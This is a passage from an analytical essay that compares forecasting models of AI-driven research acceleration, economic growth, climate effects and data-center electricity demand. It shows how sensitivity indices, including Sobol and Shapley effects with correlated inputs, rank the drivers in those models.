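E is the growth of efficiency, g the growth of research labor, and H the growth of METR's time horizon. All three are continuous yearly rates, so 0.69 means doubling each year. The software share w is the part of horizon growth that comes from software instead of compute. The tail index k is how quickly the amount of research work falls off as tasks get longer. At its central value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The parameter σ is how easily one task can replace another, with 0 meaning not at all.

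| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, E | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal | 0.45 |
| Research labor growth, g | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform | 0.11 |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform | 0.02 |
| Software share, w | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform | 0.01 |
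| Horizon growth, H | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal | 0.00 |

Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in another 7%. Tadepalli doesn't treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects the input ranges, which were chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli considers the finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint more robust. It was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws.

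Knowing efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty. Knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%, leaving 76%, so the total-order index of efficiency growth is 0.76. Tadepalli doesn't report this index for the other inputs, but the first-order figures imply it is at most 0.50 for research labor growth and at most about 0.4 for each of the rest. Those limits are too high to justify holding any of these inputs fixed.

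Which input to measure after efficiency growth depends on how fast that growth turns out to be. In the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency growth, almost none produced an explosion, so the other inputs made almost no difference. In the fastest fifth, 85% produced one, and much of the remaining uncertainty is about capability.

Horizon growth has an index of zero for this yes-or-no question, although a shorter doubling time moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by almost a year. The capability condition usually holds even when horizons grow more slowly. Replacing METR's trend since 2023 with its slower trend since 2019 would lower the central capability return from 3.45 to about 2.3, which is still well above 1.

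Efficiency growth ranks above research labor growth because its range is wider. A 10% change in either one changes the efficiency return by about 10%, but the top of the range is nearly five times the bottom for efficiency growth and 1.8 times the bottom for labor growth.

The efficiency range comes from four estimates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate of 1.17, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science benchmark. Two others, from training language and image models, are 0.99 and 0.92. The fourth, 0.09, comes from an experiment that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The experiment accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. It is unclear how much such progress would continue if compute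 were held fixed.

On its own, the low estimate gives an efficiency return of about 0.1, which rules out an explosion. Leaving it out and reweighting the other three raises the average from 1.07 to 1.26. Tadepalli averages all four estimates but bases the width of the range on each estimate's margin of error, so the low estimate falls far outside the range. The uncertainty about efficiency is probably wider than the simulation assumes, which strengthens the case for measuring efficiency first.

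### How fast and how far

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started their simulation after full automation and also asked how far an explosion would go. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it exceeds 1 in 58% of cases, close to the 56% of draws in which Tadepalli's efficiency condition holds.

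The physical and practical limit on software efficiency has a very large effect on the size of an explosion but none on whether one starts. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, twenty doublings take only about 30% longer than ten, but they improve software a millionfold instead of a thousandfold. In a reply to a reader, one of the two researchers agreed that their range for the limit was much too narrow and that they should have given more probability to very large explosions.

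In the AI Futures Model, the main driver is research taste, meaning judgment about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. After the Automated Coder, the model's next milestone is an AI with research taste as good as the best human researcher's. The final milestone is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice their lead over the median professional. Along the way, faster coding helps less and less because the company lacks the compute to run more experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment.

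*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a "taste-only singularity", in which improving taste is enough to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. Whether it happens depends on three things:

- how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one
- how quickly AI gains taste as effective compute grows
- how quickly improvements get harder to find

In the median case with Lifland's inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations each takes less time than the last. In the group's previous model, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the last. Most of the difference comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI gains taste, based on how fast AI systems have moved through the range of human ability in other skills.

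That rate also strongly influences the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. At least six other inputs can make this time longer than six and a half years. One is how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research. The forecasters' 90% interval for this speedup runs from 2-fold to 201-fold.

A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence quickly, because compute keeps growing in this model and better coding helps somewhat. Superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years in 43% of the simulations. Lifland's own probability is higher, at 60%, mainly because the model omits AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

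The assumptions about research taste are hard to check. The model assumes that a researcher about three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. A survey with 12 responses gives this rule some support within the human range. By the same rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much, but there are no humans at that level to compare it with. The model does slow the growth of taste as it approaches an assumed limit.

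Tadepalli's model has no separate input for research taste, the leading driver in the AI Futures Model. It counts an AI with better judgment than any human as more efficient at the task of choosing research directions. Tadepalli's ranking therefore can't show whether taste is important.

### How strong is the feedback now?

AI research is not yet fully automated, but a weaker form of the feedback already exists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate its present strength by multiplying three responses: how much software efficiency rises with research effort, how much AI capability rises with software efficiency, and how much research effort rises with AI capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

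Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI research to speed itself up, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity and 15% to a fourfold increase. The feedback therefore seems too weak now, though they think it is getting stronger.

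In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable. Tadepalli's model assumes a single form for that link, so its ranking can't reflect uncertainty about the form.

The 9% estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's 49% because they answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether acceleration would last as AI takes over more of the research. Feedback could also be strong enough now without the acceleration lasting. Suppose training has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, total efficiency only doubles, and then the acceleration ends. Whether a forecaster counts this temporary acceleration as a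 yes depends on how long they require it to last.

### Experiments need compute too

Automated researchers would need compute to test their ideas, and sceptics doubt there would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends mainly on how well additional labor can replace compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is higher when they are easier to substitute. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but about zero when they counted only experiments at the largest scale. If labor and compute have equal weight and AI increases labor a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, research output would rise about 330-fold with the first estimate and not at all with the second.

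Chan and colleagues think a software explosion would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones and may get better at it.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiment compute. We can't judge its importance from the low index for σ, because σ measures how well AI labor can replace human labor across tasks. Experiment compute affects the results only indirectly, through the top of the range for research labor growth, 1.15, which counts it as a research input alongside labor. With efficiency growth at its central value, using 1.15 lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. Counting past research effort this way is therefore enough to change the central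 answer on whether AI research speeds itself up from yes to no.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises a different objection, about how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. When r is above 1, the equations predict that growth reaches infinity in finite time, which is possible only if the cycle time falls rapidly toward zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more. If the first doubling in the r = 1.2 example takes eight months, the eleventh takes two and a half months, less than one such run. Companies may get around this limit by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so the objection is mainly about how extreme an explosion could get.

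Assuming fixed compute leaves out the way higher economic output pays for more research, which favors acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson and three economists, adds this effect as a second loop. The two loops reinforce each other, so progress might accelerate even if software alone couldn't sustain it.

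## Which drivers dominate forecasts of AI adoption and its economic effects?

The loop in which higher output pays for more AI research is also central to GATE, a model of the world economy that Epoch AI released in March 2025. Like DICE, GATE is an integrated assessment model, but it links the economy to AI development instead of the climate.

*GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a feedback loop between AI investment and economic output. Investment buys chips, chip factories and data centers, and pays for research on better hardware and software. Together these determine effective compute. Part of the compute trains AI systems, and the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who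 reviewed the model for Epoch, thought it handled reinvestment in chip factories better than earlier models such as Davidson's.

GATE calculates investment rather than taking it as an input. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides compute between training and running AI. It chooses the path that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time. Because labor worldwide earns about $50 trillion a year, the planner is willing to spend enormous sums to automate it sooner. With the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and Epoch AI does not present them as its own forecasts.

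### What moves GATE's results

Nobody appears to have published a global sensitivity analysis of GATE. The technical paper says sensitivity analyses are possible and encourages other researchers to try them. In its announcement, *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), Epoch AI promised a follow-up paper on the model's predictions. So far the evidence comes from people changing a few inputs by hand.

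One of those inputs is the training compute needed to automate every task. The default is 10^36.5 effective operations, which Epoch took from Cotra's biological anchors, and the permitted range is 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10^25. The gap between that run and the requirement, G in the example T = G / (c + s), is therefore 10.8 factors of ten by default and 7.3 to 15.3 across the permitted range.

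A related input, the "FLOP gap fraction", sets how much of that distance lies between automating the easiest remaining tasks and automating the last ones. Widespread automation begins after about 4.9 factors of ten at the default fraction of 0.55, after 6.5 at 0.4, and after 2.2 at 0.8. When the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin lowered the fraction to 0.4 on Epoch's website for their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin found this suspicious, since "no one has a clue about this parameter".

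Substitution between tasks affects the size of the economic gain more than its date. GATE uses a single parameter, ρ, for how well extra labor on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Values near zero mean that it does so fairly well, and large negative values mean that the economy can hardly do without any task. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labor for a fraction f of tasks and people move to the remaining ones. If ordinary capital stays fixed and labor has its default weight of 0.65 in production, output is multiplied by

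(1 − f)^[0.65 · (1/ρ − 1)]

| Substitution parameter ρ | 30% of tasks automated | 60% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (lowest permitted) | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| −0.65 (default) | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| −0.2 (highest permitted) | 4.0 | 36 |

The default corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which is also Tadepalli's central value. Substitution had little influence on whether AI research would speed itself up, but it can change a forecast of output severalfold. The evidence for the default is thin, because Epoch took it from roughly the middle of published estimates for the whole economy, which don't measure how well one task replaces another.

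Adjustment costs limit how fast the planner can build up compute. Epoch set their time scale at two years, based on 635 construction projects for chip factories, which typically took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to begin production. The other input is an exponent that determines how steeply costs rise when investment is rushed. Epoch assumed an exponent of 4 for compute, with a range of 3 to 5, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, because it considers the supply chain for AI chips unusually hard to expand. The technical paper lists adjustment costs among its most uncertain inputs, together with the compute requirement and the gap between the private and social returns to research. That list reflects only how wide the uncertainty in each input is, and there is no published estimate of how much the growth forecast changes across the range of adjustment costs.

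Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, came closest to a systematic test. They switched on three optional obstacles:

- companies capture only part of the benefit of their research
- investors think there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks
- workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks

Without these obstacles, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still passes 30% around the point of full automation. The first obstacle barely changes initial investment, but adding the second, investor uncertainty, lowers it from 24% to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho don't report the effect of investor uncertainty alone, so some of that drop could come from the two obstacles acting together.

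Ranking GATE's drivers properly would take a lot of computation. The model has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. With 40 drivers and 1,000 rows, the Saltelli design would take 42,000 runs, and each run must optimize about 800 decisions, five for each of 160 years. The optimization can also stop at a poor solution. Epoch warns that this is most likely at extreme values of substitution, risk aversion or the FLOP gap fraction, and advises users to change a setting slightly and check whether a surprising result holds. An analyst who ignored such errors would count them as interactions between drivers. Discarding the failed runs would be no better, because they cluster at the extremes of inputs that matter.

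*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a preprint on a simpler growth model, ranks its inputs by changing each by 20%, one at a time. The ranking therefore reflects how strongly growth responds to each input, but not how uncertain the input is. For productivity growth in 2050, the top input is how efficiently investment turns into AI capital, and a 1% increase in that efficiency raises growth by 0.47%. After 80 years, the top input is the basic efficiency of AI in research, with an effect of 0.68%. The preprint's scenarios vary this second input by 50% in either direction, so it might rank first at both dates if the ranking accounted for uncertainty. These figures need caution because the preprint gives two very different 80-year values for the effect of compute scaling, 0.81 in a note and 0.03 in a table.

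### The economists' objections

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of more than 20% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. Benzell's main reason was that software alone can't produce such growth. If about a quarter of work can be done remotely, AI would have to take over practically all of that work within two years to produce it.

They also criticized the use of one ρ for every pair of tasks, which requires users to judge how well, for example, trimming hedges can replace driving a bus. Benzell thought that most pairs of tasks probably replace each other quite well but that a minority of indispensable tasks would hold the economy back, so he advised users to choose strongly negative values of ρ. In the table above, with 30% of tasks automated, moving ρ from the default to −5 cuts the maximum gain in output from 80% to about 30%.

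Another gap is that GATE lets a digital worker do physical tasks without robots or other new equipment, while in reality full automation would mean replacing much of the world's machinery. Benzell also wanted the saving rate to be an input. It currently follows from the planner's preferences, so a user who expects governments or shareholders to invest more or less than the planner cannot test that directly.

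The objection most relevant to sensitivity analysis concerns the input ranges that GATE's website permits. Even with the highest compute requirement allowed, Benzell got 10% world growth in 2030. Sampling inputs from these ranges would make a surge in growth look nearly certain and suggest that no driver has much influence on whether it happens, but that result would come from the ranges themselves. Epoch also assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute and innovation.

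An economist whose review Epoch AI published was more favorable and recommended the paper for a good journal. The reviewer's main criticism was that ρ stays constant, even though AI that now takes over routine work and makes experts more valuable might later replace or supervise those experts. The reviewer thought many of the qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. The reviewer also called the adjustment-cost assumptions controversial and asked Epoch to study how investment taxes and subsidies would change the results.

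Potlogea and Ho concede that 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely and that they can't fully explain why actual investment is so far below $25 trillion. They defend GATE by arguing that it also leaves out things that would raise growth, such as AI's contribution to research outside computing and the possibility of a software intelligence explosion. They also worry that adding bottlenecks until the output looks reasonable would amount to choosing the answer in advance. They conclude that nobody should be very confident either that growth above 30% a year is impossible or that it is coming.

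Their conclusion is modest enough that most of the objections don't undermine it. The claim that rapid growth is robust to bottlenecks is weaker, because all their tests keep the investment loop, and the loop's most easily checked prediction is wrong by a wide margin. Potlogea and Ho compare it with the $500 billion announced for the Stargate data centers, which is 2% of what the model's planner would have spent in one year.

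### Small and large gains by multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% in total over ten years. His calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) has no feedback loop and fits on one line:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitably automated × cost saving per task

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" assumes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years. Companies would therefore use AI for 4.6% of all tasks. In those tasks, AI saves about 27% of labor costs, or roughly 14% of total costs. Multiplying the share of tasks by the total cost savings gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. Output grows somewhat more because higher productivity also attracts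 investment.

The formula multiplies three factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Their ranking therefore depends entirely on how far each could plausibly move. The saving on labor can't exceed 100%, which is 3.7 times Acemoglu's figure, while the share of tasks that companies automate could rise from 4.6% to 100%, which is 22 times his figure. If two forecasters use this formula and agree on labor's share of costs, any difference between them of more than 3.7 times Acemoglu's result must come at least partly from the share of tasks that companies automate.

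Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach in *AI and Growth* (2024) with their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to annual productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Even if AI saved all labor costs in the affected tasks, the share of tasks automated would have to be almost three times what Acemoglu assumes to explain the difference.

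A study that finds AI could help with 60% of tasks implies three times Acemoglu's gain only if the additional tasks are just as profitable to automate. If they are harder, a smaller share of the tasks AI could help with will be profitable to automate, and multiplying the highest published value of each factor will exaggerate the total gain.

The formula explains only part of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's. Replacing his 4.6% of tasks with 30%, the level at which GATE's default growth passes 20% a year, raises the productivity gain to 4.3%. That is a one-time increase, spread over however long the automation takes. Assuming AI saves all the labor cost in those tasks raises the gain to about 16%. GATE's default production function gives 80% for the same tasks, because AI labor can become so plentiful that output expands well beyond what the cost savings alone would allow. GATE's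 planner then reinvests part of the increase.

Acemoglu and Epoch disagree about how many tasks AI will automate, but they disagree even more about what happens once a task is automated. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI does the same work somewhat more cheaply, while in Epoch's GATE model it adds workers without limit. An analyst who varied only the three factors in Acemoglu's formula would miss this structural uncertainty.

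### AI in a climate-economy model

The pace of AI-driven growth also has the largest effect on the results in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026), which adds an AI sector to the 2023 version of DICE. In this model, AI raises productivity and automates work. It uses a lot of energy but helps the rest of the economy cut emissions and adapt to warming.

They ran two development paths. On one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year. On the other, it resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. The original model has 1.8%. With weak climate policy, the modest path adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the revolutionary path adds 0.8°C:

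| Yearly emissions in 2100 (billion tons of CO2) | Modest path | Revolutionary path |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by a larger, more automated economy | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by AI computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by AI applications | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

Ye and colleagues then varied five inputs: the damage from warming, the discount rate (how much less future benefits count than present ones), AI's help with adaptation, the decline in AI's carbon intensity, and the emissions that AI applications save. Damage had the largest effect on every outcome they examined. The optimal carbon price depended mainly on damage and the discount rate, and the three AI inputs mattered little. Arandjelović and colleagues also found that damage had the largest effect on the social cost of carbon.

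The choice of path had a larger effect than any detail of AI's emissions. The optimal carbon price in 2100 is $291 a ton on the modest path and $557 on the revolutionary one. For every dollar invested in AI in 2050, the planner spends 16 cents on cutting emissions on the modest path but only 3 cents on the revolutionary path, where high returns draw a much larger share of the money to AI. Varying the AI-specific inputs hardly changed this ratio.

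AI's own emissions are large on the revolutionary path, as the table shows, but they rank low as a source of uncertainty because they depend mostly on how much AI equipment the economy builds, which the path determines. In a small factor-mapping exercise, Ye and colleagues also worked backward to find what would stop AI from adding to emissions. AI applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% on the modest path and 90% on the revolutionary path.

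The ranking of the five inputs is less precise than it appears. Ye and colleagues seem to have varied the inputs one at a time, which would hide interactions between them. They used three published damage functions and four published discount rates, but took the values for the AI inputs from bell curves fitted to the literature, so the ranges aren't directly comparable. The development path is the driver with the greatest influence on warming and the least evidence about AI itself, but it is not one of the five inputs and has no range or probability. Ye and colleagues had little direct evidence for the revolutionary path and based it on past industrial revolutions.

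### How much electricity data centers will need

Official forecasts of electricity demand put the speed of adoption in a similar position. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. It then set out four scenarios for 2035:

| Scenario | Main change | Demand in 2035 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | current trends | about 1,200 |
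| Lift-Off | faster AI adoption, fewer supply constraints | about 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | more efficient hardware, software and buildings | about 970 |
| Headwinds | slower adoption, more bottlenecks | about 700 |

Changes in adoption and supply constraints together raise or lower electricity demand by about 500 terawatt-hours, while better efficiency lowers it by about 230. The larger effect combines at least two drivers. A shortage of grid connections and a lack of customers would both lower demand, and a utility deciding whether to build a power line needs to know which to expect. Swapping one driver at a time between the Lift-Off and Headwinds scenarios, as Marangoni and colleagues did with the climate scenarios, would separate their effects.

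Efficiency may also be less independent of demand than it is in the scenarios. Cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it, so some of the 230 terawatt-hours could be offset by additional demand.

### Measuring adoption

Forecasters who want to base adoption estimates on data rather than judgment usually use the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. The Bureau then broadened the question to any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping. The share rose to about 18%, although firms' use of AI had not suddenly changed.

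Eight months later, adoption measured with the same broader question was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). The new wording had therefore raised measured adoption by about twice as much as eight months of actual change in adoption.

A forecaster who missed the new wording would predict much faster adoption. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate, a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months implies that half of all firms will use AI about three and a half years after the latest reading. Treating the series as a rise from 10% to 22% over the same period shortens that to about 11 months.

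Even the correct comparison is imprecise, because half a point of error in each reading can move the date by about two years. If the true readings were 18.5% and 21.5%, the wait would be about four and a half years. If they were 17.5% and 22.5%, it would be a little over two and a half. Eight months of data are therefore not yet enough to estimate adoption speed with much precision.

The survey also differs from the economic models because it counts firms rather than tasks. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as one that has automated most of its accounting. Acemoglu's formula uses the share of tasks for which companies find AI profitable, and GATE produces the share AI can do. Adoption could reach 50% of firms while companies automate 5% of tasks, or stay at 22% while the firms that already use AI automate much more of their work. To narrow the range of economic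 forecasts, the survey would have to measure how much of a firm's work AI does and what it saves.

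## What happens to a ranking when the drivers move together?

The indices in the worked example assume that knowing one driver's value does not help a forecaster predict the others. That assumption is hard to defend for compute and software growth, because at least three things link them.

The most obvious reason drivers move together is a common cause. An AI company that raises more money buys more chips and hires more researchers, so both tend to grow faster in a boom and slower in a slump. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds such a cause into the Full Takeoff Model. It assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. After that, the labor and capital in hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the labor in software research grows by 25% instead of about 20%. The share of the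 world's AI chips used for the largest training run also triples each year until it reaches a cap.

Feedback also links the drivers, because better AI earns revenue that pays for compute and research, which in turn produce better AI. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the output of each time step in that model determines how much capital, compute and automation the next one starts with. GATE has a similar investment loop. If a model's equations already contain the loop, also correlating the inputs to represent it would count the same effect twice.

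The third link comes from estimation. Nobody observes software progress directly, so researchers often calculate it as a remainder. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this with METR's time horizons:

software growth = (horizon growth / e) − compute growth

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, which they put at about 0.45. They estimate that software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If they have overestimated compute growth, they have underestimated software growth by the same amount, so the sum is unaffected. The data therefore constrain the sum more tightly than the split, and errors in the two rates tend to have opposite signs.

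Investment makes the correlation between compute growth and software growth positive, while estimation makes it negative. If the two effects roughly cancel, a forecaster might wrongly treat the drivers as unrelated. News of a spending cut would still lower the forecasts of both rates, and a downward correction to past compute growth would still raise the estimate of software growth.

### The example with correlated growth rates

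Suppose that in T = G / (c + s), compute growth c and software growth s have a correlation of ρ, while the gap G stays independent of both. Each driver still has two equally likely values. The probability that both growth rates are slow is (1 + ρ)/4, the same as the probability that both are fast. Each of the two mixed cases has probability (1 − ρ)/4.

At ρ = +0.5, slow compute growth comes with slow software growth 75% of the time. Averaged over the two gaps, the wait is 10 years if both rates are slow and 6 years if only compute growth is slow. The average wait with slow compute growth is therefore 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6, or 9.0 years. With fast compute growth it is 0.25 × 7.5 + 0.75 × 5, or 5.6 years. Both averages are about 1.69 years from the overall mean, so their variance is 2.85. Dividing by the total variance, now 11.42, gives compute growth a first-order index of 0.249, three times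 its value under independence.

At ρ = −0.5, slow compute growth usually comes with fast software growth. The averages are 7.0 years for slow compute growth and 6.9 for fast, so knowing the rate of compute growth barely helps a forecaster predict the date. The first-order index for compute growth is 0.0005.

| Measure | Driver | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | Gap G | 0.697 | 0.589 | 0.520 |
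| | Software growth s | 0.184 | 0.276 | 0.372 |
| | Compute growth c | 0.0005 | 0.080 | 0.249 |
| | Sum | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| Total-order index | Gap G | 0.728 | 0.630 | 0.568 |
| | Software growth s | 0.302 | 0.323 | 0.203 |
| | Compute growth c | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.066 |
| Shapley effect | Gap G | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.548 |
| | Software growth s | 0.241 | 0.299 | 0.291 |
| | Compute growth c | 0.048 | 0.092 | 0.161 |

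The equation is the same in all three columns, so faster compute growth saves the same amount of time in each. The columns differ only in how much we can infer about software growth from compute growth.

At ρ = +0.5, the first-order indices add up to more than one because compute growth and software growth carry some of the same information, and each index includes all of it. The total-order index of compute growth has fallen to 0.066 because knowing software growth changes the odds on compute growth from 50-50 to 75-25, which leaves less to learn. Hart and Gremaud (2018) point out in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* that a first-order index can't exceed the total-order index when the inputs are independent. Here the inputs are correlated, and the first-order index is the larger of the two for both growth rates.

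*Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that there is no unique way to split the variance when inputs are correlated, so Sobol indices don't clearly identify where the uncertainty comes from. The total-order index still has one useful meaning. Hart and Gremaud describe it as the error, as a share of the variance, in the best possible approximation of the model that leaves the driver out.

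Ignoring a positive correlation also makes the forecast too narrow. The variance of T is 19% higher at ρ = +0.5 than under independence, because the two growth rates are less likely to offset each other.

### Ranking correlated drivers

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated drivers as a group. The gap is independent of the pair (c, s), so the variance splits into separate shares. At ρ = +0.5, the gap alone explains 52.0%, the pair alone 43.2%, and their interaction 4.8%. Grouping is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to study the requirement or the pace of progress. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider it unsatisfactory because an analyst may need a figure for each driver, for example to choose between studying chips and studying algorithms.

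Another approach is to report more than one index per driver. Kucherenko and colleagues developed a way to estimate first-order and total-order indices for dependent inputs. Their method requires sampling from conditional distributions, such as the distribution of software growth when compute growth is slow. Mara and Tarantola later separated "full" indices, which include the effect of a driver's statistical dependence on the others, from "independent" indices, which exclude it. Each kind has a first-order and a total version, so every driver gets four indices.

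Among the four indices, the full first-order index is the ordinary first-order index, and the independent total index is the ordinary total-order index. For compute growth at ρ = +0.5, the first is 0.249 and the second is 0.066. A forecaster could therefore get most of what they would gain from learning compute growth by learning the other drivers instead.

Shapley effects provide a single number instead. The statistician Art Owen borrowed the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Imagine learning the drivers one at a time and crediting each with the share of variance it explains when its turn comes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley effect is the average over every possible order. Three drivers can come in six orders. At ρ = +0.5, compute growth earns the following:

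| When compute growth becomes known | Number of orders | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.249 |
| After the gap only | 1 | 0.277 |
| After software growth only | 1 | 0.060 |
| Last | 2 | 0.066 |

The figure for "after the gap only" is the share explained by the gap and compute together, 0.797, minus the 0.520 explained by the gap alone. Compute's average over the six orders is (2 × 0.249 + 0.277 + 0.060 + 2 × 0.066) / 6, or 0.161. The same calculation gives 0.291 for software growth and 0.548 for the gap.

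Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to one. With independent inputs, they lie between the first-order and total-order indices. This is usually true with correlated inputs too, but Iooss and Prieur found an exception in the model Y = X1 + X2 · X3. When X1 and X3 have a correlation of about 0.7, the Shapley effect of X3 is higher than both its first-order and total-order indices.

Calculating Shapley effects takes a lot of computation. The inputs of a 33-input model can be ordered in about 9 × 10³⁶ ways, so Song, Nelson and Staum proposed an algorithm that samples orders at random. Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 runs for the Ishigami function, which has only three inputs. They also got satisfactory results from an emulator fitted to 200 runs, but precision deteriorated quickly with 100 or 50.

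### Credit for a driver the model never uses

The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can assign importance to an input that does not appear in the model's equations. Iooss and Prieur show this with the model Y = X1 and a second input, X2, that is correlated with X1 but does not affect Y. If the correlation is ρ, the Shapley effect of X2 is ρ²/2, which is 0.125 when ρ is 0.5.

When a Shapley ranking gives credit to an added correlated input, other inputs lose that credit. In the original example with independent drivers, compute growth has a Shapley effect of 0.092. Suppose an analyst adds growth in job advertisements for data-center technicians as an input, and it exactly tracks compute growth. Both inputs then get 0.044. Compute growth loses about half its score because the analyst listed the same information twice, so a Shapley ranking depends on which correlated inputs the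 analyst chose to include.

Iooss and Prieur reply, in effect, that the credit given to X2 reflects real information, because someone who learned X2 would know more about Y. The total-order index of zero shows that X2 matters only through its correlation with X1. A Shapley effect close to zero shows that an input contributes neither directly nor through its links to other inputs, so an analyst can safely fix it.

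This is a good reply for a forecaster deciding what to measure. Job advertisements may be public while a company's compute is secret, so measuring them could be the easiest way to narrow the forecast. The reply doesn't help a government that wants to slow AI down, because banning the advertisements wouldn't remove any chips. The government needs to know what each driver does in the equations and whether changing one would change another.

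### Putting the cause into the model

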